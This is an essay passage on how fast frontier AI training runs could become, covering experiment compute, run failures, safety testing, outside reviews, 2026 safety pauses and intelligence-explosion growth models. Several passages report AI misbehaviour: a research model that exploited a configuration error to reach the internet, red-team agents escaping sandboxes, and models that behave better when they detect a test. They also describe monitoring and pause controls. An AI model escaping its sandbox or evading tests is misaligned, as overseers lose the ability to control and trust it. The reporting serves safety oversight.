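Reed and Davidson disagree partly because they are considering different kinds of work. Reed mostly considers tasks such as running companies, curing diseases and designing weapons, and Davidson agrees that AI will need real-world data for these. But to speed up training, AI mainly has to get better at AI research, where the developer can watch its agents' experiments fail and turn the failures into new tasks.

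Davidson's conclusion depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. Suppose that, without data problems, successive improvements would take 4, 2, 1 and ½ months. If data problems make each one take 1.5 times as long, they take 6, 3, 1½ and ¾ months. But if the slowdown doubles at every step, from 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12, every improvement takes six months and progress never accelerates. Davidson reasons that each later step lacks human examples, like the one before it. That makes sense for producing examples, but checking them might keep getting harder as the work moves further beyond what people can judge.

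He also assumes that past software progress can continue without human experts. Anson Ho suggested for Epoch AI that much of that progress came from better data. If so, and if people supplied most of that data, we can't expect the same gains after AI surpasses them. Davidson accepts that forecasts of an intelligence explosion, including his own, may have been too aggressive for this reason.

His third premise is that a learning method can transfer to a new subject even when a trained model can't. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, but it had a perfect simulator of each game, so it is weak evidence about subjects that nobody can simulate. People are better evidence because they learn jobs that evolution never prepared them for, though usually through years of real practice.

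Reed's argument depends on practice in one area helping little in another. The results from *Agent World Model* count somewhat against this, but its benchmarks tested the same general skill of using software tools. The Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations", though his company would sell fewer environments if a small number were enough.

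AI research falls somewhere between chess and running a business in how quickly it provides feedback. An agent can time a new kernel in seconds and test a change to nanoGPT in minutes, as often as needed. Testing ideas that work only in large models still requires a large run, but shorter runs would ease this shortage. If full-scale runs took three days, a developer could learn from 30 of them in the time one takes now.

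## Laboratory practice: engineering, testing and release

Developers use most of their research computing outside the final run. Once the run ends, they still have to test the model and decide whether to use or release it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both chose delays several times longer than a three-day run.

### Computing outside the final run

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how three developers divided their spending on computing for research and development:

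| Developer | Period | Total spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Z.ai and MiniMax are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs by converting each model's training FLOP into GPU-hours and multiplying by a rental price. MiniMax's share is high partly because of its Hailuo video models. Without them it falls to about 12%, which is slightly too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

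The rest of the money pays for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the company never releases. The final run's share of the arithmetic is probably higher than its share of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. Some jobs fail, and chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs.

If a developer used one cluster for everything and divided its computing as OpenAI did, a three-day final run would come with about 28 days of other computing. With MiniMax's proportions, the other computing would take about ten days. Faster chips would shorten this work too, and many small experiments are easier to spread over a large cluster than a single run because they can run at the same time. But researchers often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next.

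An AI with better judgement might need fewer experiments. Companies behind the frontier should also need fewer, because they can copy what worked for the leaders. The evidence for this is weak, since MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's share doesn't.

### What goes wrong in a large run

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a training run on up to 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of these interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults, mostly in the GPUs and their memory.

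One broken GPU can stop all the others because they need its results to finish the training step. Developers therefore regularly save the state of the run as a checkpoint. After a failure, software replaces the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. Meta automated most of this process and, despite failures, spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

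Training can go wrong even when the hardware works. In a loss spike, the model's error suddenly jumps, and it may not come back down by itself. Google's engineers saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM in 2022. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of text. The skipped text wasn't bad, since it caused no spike when they trained on it from a different checkpoint. Developers have since found ways to prevent spikes. Moonshot modified the Muon optimizer to keep certain values from growing too large, and reported no spikes in the 15.5 trillion tokens of Kimi K2's pretraining.

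Silent errors are harder to notice, because a chip returns a wrong number without warning. Google expected one to affect the training of Gemini 1.0 Ultra every week or two. Engineers can catch them by repeating a calculation on another machine and checking that the results match exactly, but doing this for every calculation would double the computation the run requires.

### Failures in a three-day run

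Meta's record works out to one interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs training for 90 days would have about 4,300 interruptions, one every half hour. Three million GPUs training for three days would use the same number of GPU-hours and have as many interruptions, but one would come every minute, and each would stop 30 times as many GPUs.

A standard approximation gives the cost:

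**share of time lost ≈ time to save ÷ interval between saves + (restart time + half the interval) ÷ time between failures**

A training run loses time to saving checkpoints and, after each failure, to restarting and repeating lost work. Saving more often takes more time but leaves less work to repeat, so there is a best interval between saves. Suppose saving takes ten seconds and restarting takes ten minutes. At the best interval, the developer loses about 10% of its time if a failure occurs every three hours, and over 40% if one occurs every half hour.

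*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a Meta run on about 100,000 GPUs spent only 44% of its time on useful training when every GPU had to be working. Meta's engineers then divided the cluster into groups, each with its own copy of the model, so that when a GPU failed, only its group dropped out. This cut the stall after a failure from ten minutes to three and raised useful training time to 80%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that ByteDance reached 97% over three months on a smaller cluster of 9,600 GPUs.

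Three-minute stalls would still be unworkable with a failure every minute. To lose no more than 10% of a three-day run, the developer would have to limit each stall of the whole cluster to six seconds. It would be better to keep the rest of the cluster running when part of it fails. If each failure disabled a group of 10,000 GPUs for ten minutes, about ten groups would be missing at any time, or 100,000 of the three million GPUs. The run would lose only about 3% of its computing power. This requires no new physics, and an AI very good at engineering could plausibly write the software.

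Faster chips would avoid most of the problem. If each chip did 30 times as much work and failed no more often than an H100, 100,000 of them could finish in three days with about 140 failures. They would come every half hour, as in the 90-day run. (A completely new chip would probably fail more often at first.)

A short run also leaves less time to notice a mistake. If engineers need a day to find a silent error and have to repeat that day's work, they lose about 1% of a 90-day run but a third of a three-day one. An AI could watch the run continuously and react in seconds. If the whole run failed, the developer could start again after losing three days instead of three months, but would waste just as much computation.

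### What testing involves and how long it takes

Capability tests are the quickest. The developer gives the model problems in programming, science and other subjects, and software or another model grades the answers. Thousands of copies of the model can work at once, so most of these tests take only hours.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A clumsy prompt or a missing tool can make a capable model look harmless, so testers must try to bring out its full ability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this effort among the commitments shared by developers' policies. The policies also set out when to test, which may be during training, before deployment and after deployment.

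Alignment tests check whether a model will cheat, deceive its users or get around a safeguard when it has the chance. Testers build realistic situations and review the model's actions and reasoning. A model may behave better when a situation looks like a test, and more computing power doesn't solve that problem.

The time developers allow for all this varies widely. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card describing the model's safety testing, and released it in March 2023. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe.

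In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A developer can therefore finish testing in days if it accepts a greater risk of missing something, but this doesn't show that anyone can test thoroughly in days.

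The wait before release has sometimes been long in 2026 too. In a reply to a critic, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June. In the meantime, it strengthened safeguards against cyberattacks while selected partners used the models for defence.

### Outside review

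METR reviewed four of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. The first review covered the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026), and the second covered the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). The last two were *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026).

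| Subject | What METR reviewed | Review published | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Report of February 11 | March 12 | 29 days |
| Automated research | Report of February | May 8 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Misalignment | August report, on models as of July 15 | October 20 | 97 days |
| Automated research | August report, on models as of July 15 | November 5 | 113 days |

These times cover more than the work itself. The last two include the weeks Anthropic took to write its own report, and METR also had to give Anthropic time to check for confidential information. A developer that wants an outside opinion before its next step still has to wait for all of it. Mowshowitz complains in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that even a month's lag now seems long.

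The October review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could veto publication but removed nothing. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. METR placed less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

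That reasoning wouldn't work for a singularity-level AI, because its abilities would by definition be enormous. Reviewers would need strong evidence that the AI was aligned or that the safeguards could contain it, the part of the case METR found weakest. Review could therefore take longer even as training gets faster.

In the November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had finished training newer models by the time the review came out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the training completion dates of three internal models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4. Model 3 finished in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

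Anthropic has since given six METR researchers the same access as employees, which should let them start work before the company has written a report. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who doubts that six people can audit a frontier developer.

### What AI can speed up

AI can already do a good deal of the work around a training run. It can repair failed jobs, write new tests, read millions of lines of a model's output and search for ways around safeguards. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models trying to break out of its research environments, and in the autumn the models found previously unknown software flaws.

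The best measurement of the overall effect comes from METR's 11-week investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

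The gap between 12 and 1.9 is what one would expect if much of the process hadn't sped up. But the productivity figure is self-reported and refers to the newest model, while the benchmark trend covers a whole year. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress. Outsiders can't check this well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

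Some tests take a minimum amount of time, however clever the tester is. To find out what a model might do during a month of independent work, testers have to let it work for a long time. As with long tasks in reinforcement learning, adding chips doesn't shorten the wait.

Trials with people are another example. To find out whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, researchers compare volunteers who have access to the model with volunteers who don't. Amodei cites concerning results from such trials as a reason for Anthropic's strict biological safeguards. Volunteers read, learn and make mistakes at human speed, so a trial with real laboratory work can easily take weeks. If researchers used simulated volunteers instead, they would probably have to check them against real ones again for each much more capable model.

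People also have to make decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to the public. The meetings can be short, but understanding the evidence takes time, and an AI can't simply take over that job when people are deciding whether to trust it or its successor.

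Even a quick human response is slow relative to a short training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the activity. In a run that trains a model 30 times as fast, an hour covers as much training as 30 hours do now. The developer would have to let software stop the run before people review the alert. OpenAI's central control system provides part of this capability, since it can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

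Monitoring also takes computing power, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the inference computation being monitored. This is a modest amount, and extra chips can supply it without lengthening the run.

### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's first long delay followed a security incident in July that involved its models and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI also found that its upcoming Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while engineers strengthened the environments where the models train. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until smaller runs provided more evidence about how the model would behave.

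On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed reinforcement learning on October 1. AI is good at finding and repairing software flaws, so a later pause of this kind might be much shorter.

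OpenAI has made such checks a regular part of training. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In the longer term, it wants developers to produce a safety case, a complete, evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards, and acknowledges that the new requirements slow its releases.

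On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if its safety work hadn't progressed enough by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and to build computing systems that better protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

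Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If training took three days and nothing else took any time, a 14-day wait would allow about 21 generations a year, each built with the help of the last, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six.

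A developer can choose to skip these delays, unlike the latency wall, and it has competitive reasons to do so. Amodei calls six weeks substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively and asked for common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind (Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). A legal waiting period would be harder to skip, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump both disagreed with Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

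So far, developers have waited longer as models have become more capable. Astra's possible cyberattack abilities led to stricter controls in August, and Amodei justifies the longer waits by the prospect of AI that can build its own successor. A singularity-level AI would give a cautious developer much stronger reasons to wait, though a reckless developer would also have much more to gain by going ahead.

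### Four Gemini models in five weeks

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and November 18, or one every week or two. At first glance, this pace seems to show that the cycle has already become very short.

They could all be new pretraining runs on staggered schedules, if Google divided its chips among them.

More likely, at least some of them share a base model. A developer can give one pretrained model several rounds of post-training and release the result of each, as ChinaTalk's account of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests Anthropic did. A developer can also distil the model into smaller, cheaper versions, as Google did in 2024 when it trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro.

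Release dates alone can't settle the question. Published training FLOP for each model would nearly settle it, and identical tokens and the same training data cut-off would at least suggest a common base. Without such evidence, we can't infer much from the number of releases about how long Google needs to pretrain a model. Anthropic's internal models give a better idea of the pace, because METR's dates for them mark the end of training. Those dates were roughly one to two months apart.

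## Growth models and forecasts: how quickly generations could follow one another

People still ran the research behind Anthropic's internal models, but several researchers have used economic growth models to estimate how quickly generations could follow one another once AI does all the research. In these growth models, better AI does more research, which produces better AI, but new ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up only if the first effect is stronger.

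### Trading smarter models for shorter runs

In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought asked whether having to train each new model would slow this loop. As in his work on data, he considers a software intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips, where "software" means training methods, data and the tools around a model. He counts software as having doubled when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.

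Davidson first ignores retraining. His median estimate in that case is that software must double about five times before progress becomes twice as fast, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

With retraining, each generation takes two steps. The AI finds better methods, and then the developer uses them to train a new model. Generations can come twice as fast only if both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software halve the first step, but the second stays the same if the developer uses every gain to train a smarter model. The developer therefore needs a sixth doubling, which it uses to train an equally capable model with half the computation, in half the time. Needing six doublings instead of five makes the acceleration take about 20% longer.

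Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. In Davidson's extreme case, one doubling of software doubles the pace of progress. With retraining, this requires two doublings, so the acceleration takes twice as long.

A developer can also split a large gain in training efficiency between shortening the run and making the model more capable. In an example from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, training becomes 30 times as efficient. The developer can then cut a two-month run to 20 days and have a tenfold gain left for capability. Eth and Davidson argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero.

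Under Davidson's rule, training runs halve in length with every six doublings of software. Cutting a 100-day run to about three days takes five halvings, so software must double 30 times, a billionfold improvement. Only a factor of 32 goes into shorter runs, and the rest goes into smarter models. If the first doubling took a month and the pace then rose smoothly, all 30 would take about nine months. Training in days is therefore possible in this model, but it comes late in the explosion and doesn't start it.

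The calculation assumes that developers can split training across enough chips to finish sooner, which the latency wall may prevent. If it does, Davidson notes, retraining could slow the explosion much more. He also assumes that software improvement and training happen one after the other, which is too pessimistic, since researchers can keep improving the software while a model trains.

### If full automation came suddenly

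Davidson also built a spreadsheet that starts on the day a developer finishes an AI able to do all AI research. In this scenario, training the AI took 100 days and 10²⁹ FLOP, and software improves about ten times as fast as it does today. The developer uses half of the computation to find better methods and half to train the AI further.

At first the better methods make little difference, because the AI has already had 100 days of training. After 60 more days, its total effective training has grown by only 60%. The added training then makes the AI a better researcher, so its methods improve faster and each day of training adds more than the day before.

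The simulation ends when software becomes infinitely good. Real progress would reach some limit earlier, but the end point is convenient for comparing scenarios:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With a 30-day first run | With a 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 2 | 3 months | Not given | 10 months |
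| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

In the central case of three doublings, each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into five months. Retraining extends the total to 16 months if the first training run took 100 days, or 10 months if it took 30 days.

The delay is much larger than 20% because the spreadsheet combines a run of today's length with progress ten times as fast as today's. In the earlier calculation, developers shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time AI takes over. The right estimate depends on how suddenly progress speeds up. Anthropic's progress has sped up while people still direct the work, which suggests the change will be gradual. But if the press estimate for GPT-6 Astra is right, frontier runs haven't started getting shorter.

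Davidson concludes that the explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already shortened to a month or less, or AI can improve a lot without retraining. He calls the work a rough research note and says he is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note is also inconsistent in places. For example, its table shows effective training growing 13-fold in 200 days, while the text gives the figure as 100-fold.

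### Improvements that don't need a new run

The column without retraining covers improvements that take effect at once. Davidson's examples are better prompts, better use of tools, programs that let a model work as an agent, and ways to run the model more cheaply. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training, might also count. The central case would take five months if all progress were of this kind, 16 months if none were, and something in between for a mixture.

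Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that a single post-training innovation often lets a model match, in a particular area, one trained with five times as much computation, and occasionally one trained with 100 times as much. A developer could therefore release several better models in quick succession without repeating pretraining. But the gains probably shrink as the same base model is improved repeatedly, and a new network design usually can't reuse the old weights.

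The 16-month figure already includes continued training, because the spreadsheet adds each model's new training to the old. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the analysis of the latency wall, has made a version in which every new model is trained from scratch.

### Whether progress would accelerate on fixed chips

Eth and Davidson explain the conditions for an explosion with an example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, and the one after that takes even less time. If this pattern continues, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If the second doubling takes six papers instead, it lasts three months and the third lasts four and a half, so progress slows down.

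Researchers summarise this with *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden start from Epoch AI's estimate of *r* for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Step | Estimate of *r* |
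|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows smarter models | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't try methods on ever larger clusters | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate is only just above 1, and several of the steps are guesses. For the second step, Davidson and Houlden chose a factor of 2, between the 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 instead would make the final estimate almost exactly 1. They give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for *r* and about a 60% chance that progress accelerates, at least initially.

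Their main formula shows how fast it would accelerate:

**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1))**

Here *p* is how many times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. At the median values of 0.3 for *p* and 1.2 for *r*, each doubling of software takes only 3.4% less time than the one before. Software would have to double about 20 times before the pace doubled, compared with five in the retraining model. Most of the speed-up would come from the initial jump, when AI first takes over the research.

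One estimate is that an AI able to replace each human researcher with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. The copies would provide 900 times as much labour, but they would duplicate some of each other's work and have to share the same chips for experiments.

Progress can be fast for a while even if it never accelerates. In Eth and Davidson's example with *r* at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and the fifth takes 100 days, yet software improves about 30-fold in just under a year. If training efficiency improved as much, a developer could retrain the same model in about a thirtieth of the time without new chips.

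### Experiments need computation too

The main objection is that researchers need computation as well as ideas. Past progress in software came while the supply of chips was growing rapidly, and much of it may have depended on that growth. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who work several times faster still have to wait for cluster time, power and clean data to check their ideas. Davidson and Houlden also cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. A tenfold gain would cut the hypothetical 116-day run to about 12 days, but only for a model of the same ability.

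Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. A very capable AI could also catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and choose more informative experiments.

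Davidson and Houlden also argue that growth in computing hasn't let developers run many more experiments near the size of a frontier run, because the frontier runs have grown too. If these experiments are the most important ones, past progress didn't depend on running more and more of them. But many ideas work only in small models, and an AI that finds ideas 100 times as fast can't test 100 times as many at full scale.

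The dispute is partly about a mathematical assumption. Davidson and Houlden multiply labour by computation, each raised to a fixed power:

**research input = labour^½ × computation^½**

When computation is held constant, 100 times as much labour gives ten times the research input, and more labour always helps. But if an idea has no value until it is tested, and each test needs a fixed amount of computation, research input stops rising once every chip is busy with useful experiments. More labour then helps only if it is used to choose better experiments or reduce the computation they need. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their results depend heavily on the assumed relationship between labour and computation.

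METR reports that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as a year ago, though its researchers wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. This gives some evidence about partial automation. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the report, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Growth in computation hasn't accelerated, so software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Under a formula like Davidson and Houlden's, the labour needed rises with the square of the software speedup, so this takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first.

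Her estimate is close to the 12-fold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported, but this is weak confirmation because the staff were guessing and Cotra considers her own figure very uncertain. By the same arithmetic, if software accounts for half of normal progress, making overall progress ten times as fast would require software to progress 19 times as fast. That would take about 360 times as much labour, even before counting the growing difficulty of finding ideas. A singularity-level AI might well supply this much labour, but whether the square rule would still hold at that scale is unknown.

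### What the estimates imply for run length

Davidson and Houlden ran their simulation many times, varying the uncertain inputs, and found about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit three years of AI progress into one year and about a 20% chance that it would fit in ten. They expect that progress averaged over a year won't be 30 times as fast as today's without a major change in how AI works.

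Their results don't include run lengths, but the retraining model gives a way to estimate them. If developers shortened a 100-day run in proportion to the overall pace of progress, as the L = 1/*g* rule also suggests, the results would be:

| Progress at today's pace | Time it would take | Davidson and Houlden's chance | Estimated run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year | About 60% | 33 days |
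| 3 years | 4 months | About 40% | 11 days |
| 10 years | 1 year | About 20% | 10 days |
| 10 years | 4 months | About 10% | 3 days |

This rough method gives about a 10% chance that three-day runs would make sense for several months, but only if AI has already automated all AI research and nobody pauses for safety or legal reasons. Developers would also have to be able to complete such short runs efficiently. Davidson and Houlden have little confidence in their specific numbers.

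They also tested a version in which developers have to use some of their software gains to shorten training runs. The chance of three years' progress in one year rose from 56% to 57%, and the chance of ten years' progress from 17% to 19%. The chances barely changed because retraining has two effects in this version that nearly cancel out. It slows any acceleration, but it also slows the later deceleration, because developers can let their runs grow longer again as progress slows.

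### What better chips would add

All these estimates hold the number and quality of chips fixed. But developers would keep buying chips, and a singularity-level AI would also design better ones.

With more computing power, a lab can run more copies of the AI and more experiments. Doubling it doubles both of these inputs in Davidson and Houlden's formula. With their median values for the other parameters, software progress would become about 1.5 times as fast. A doubling of software speeds up later progress by only about 3.5%, because in the formula it adds copies but no experiments, and because the next ideas are harder to find.

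Research on chips has also had high returns. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate that each doubling of total research spending on GPUs between 2006 and 2022 halved the cost of computing about five times, though they say the estimate may be too high. By that estimate, *r* is about 5 for GPUs, so running out of ideas is less of a danger for the chip loop than for the software loop.

The chip loop is slower because someone has to make and install the chips. Even if everyone trusted an AI's design, it would take at least four months to go from a finished layout to a large cluster. If software doubled every month, it would improve 16-fold in those four months, so the new chips would have to be 16 times as fast as the old ones to contribute as much. The next generation of chips would be at least another four months away unless the developer overlapped the generations.

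Chips become more important as software progress slows. In the example with *r* at 0.7, the fifth doubling of software takes 100 days, nearly as long as the fastest plausible chip cycle. New chips four times as fast would then contribute more than software over the same period. The most plausible order is therefore a burst of software progress on existing chips, followed by slower growth that depends increasingly on new chips. Training runs could become short during the burst, well before any chip designed by the new AI reaches a data centre.

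### Current forecasts

The most prominent recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues say that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this milestone as roughly the point where a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

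Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI causes about 80% of the present acceleration, and Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance by November 2026.

They then extrapolated several trends, including research taste, the ability to choose good experiments, which they consider a major limit on automation. At its recent rate of improvement, research taste would reach the required level in July or September 2027. The trend in productivity gains reported by Anthropic's staff gave a date of mid-2028, and the trend in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date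 was February 2027.

These methods agree fairly well, but several depend on the same report about one company. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR thought none of these could explain why it lasted so long. Anthropic's redactions cover most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that the debate most urgently needs far more, and better, concrete evidence.

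Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to his summary in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility.

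Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, made his forecast in May, before METR's report. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he puts the chance that an AI could plausibly build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that he puts the chance at 30% for 2027.

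Clark bases this on many tests of skills used in AI research. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI can reproduce the results of published papers. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, AI agents fine-tune small models, and by April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions trained by human experts.

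Clark thinks AI can't yet produce radically new ideas but may not need to. In his view, most progress comes from making a system larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. He expects an AI to train its successor with smaller models before frontier ones, because frontier models cost much more and require hard work from many people. His forecast is about autonomy rather than speed, since an AI could manage every part of a training run by itself and still need three months to finish it.

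On a contrary view, AI will keep improving quickly, but how soon its effects arrive will depend mainly on how fast people and institutions change. That wouldn't rule out short training runs, since a developer could train models in days even if most organisations took years to adopt them. But AI progress itself may be slower on open-ended tasks than on those with checkable answers. METR measured Anthropic's pace by scores on well-specified tests, as Mother Jones points out, so the result may overstate how close AI is to choosing research directions by itself.

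None of these forecasters predicts that frontier models will train in days. The AI Futures Project and Clark predict when AI will be able to do certain kinds of work, while the contrary view is mainly about how quickly society will change. Eth and Davidson come closest, writing that training time could approach zero, but they present this as one way a software explosion could continue and give no date.
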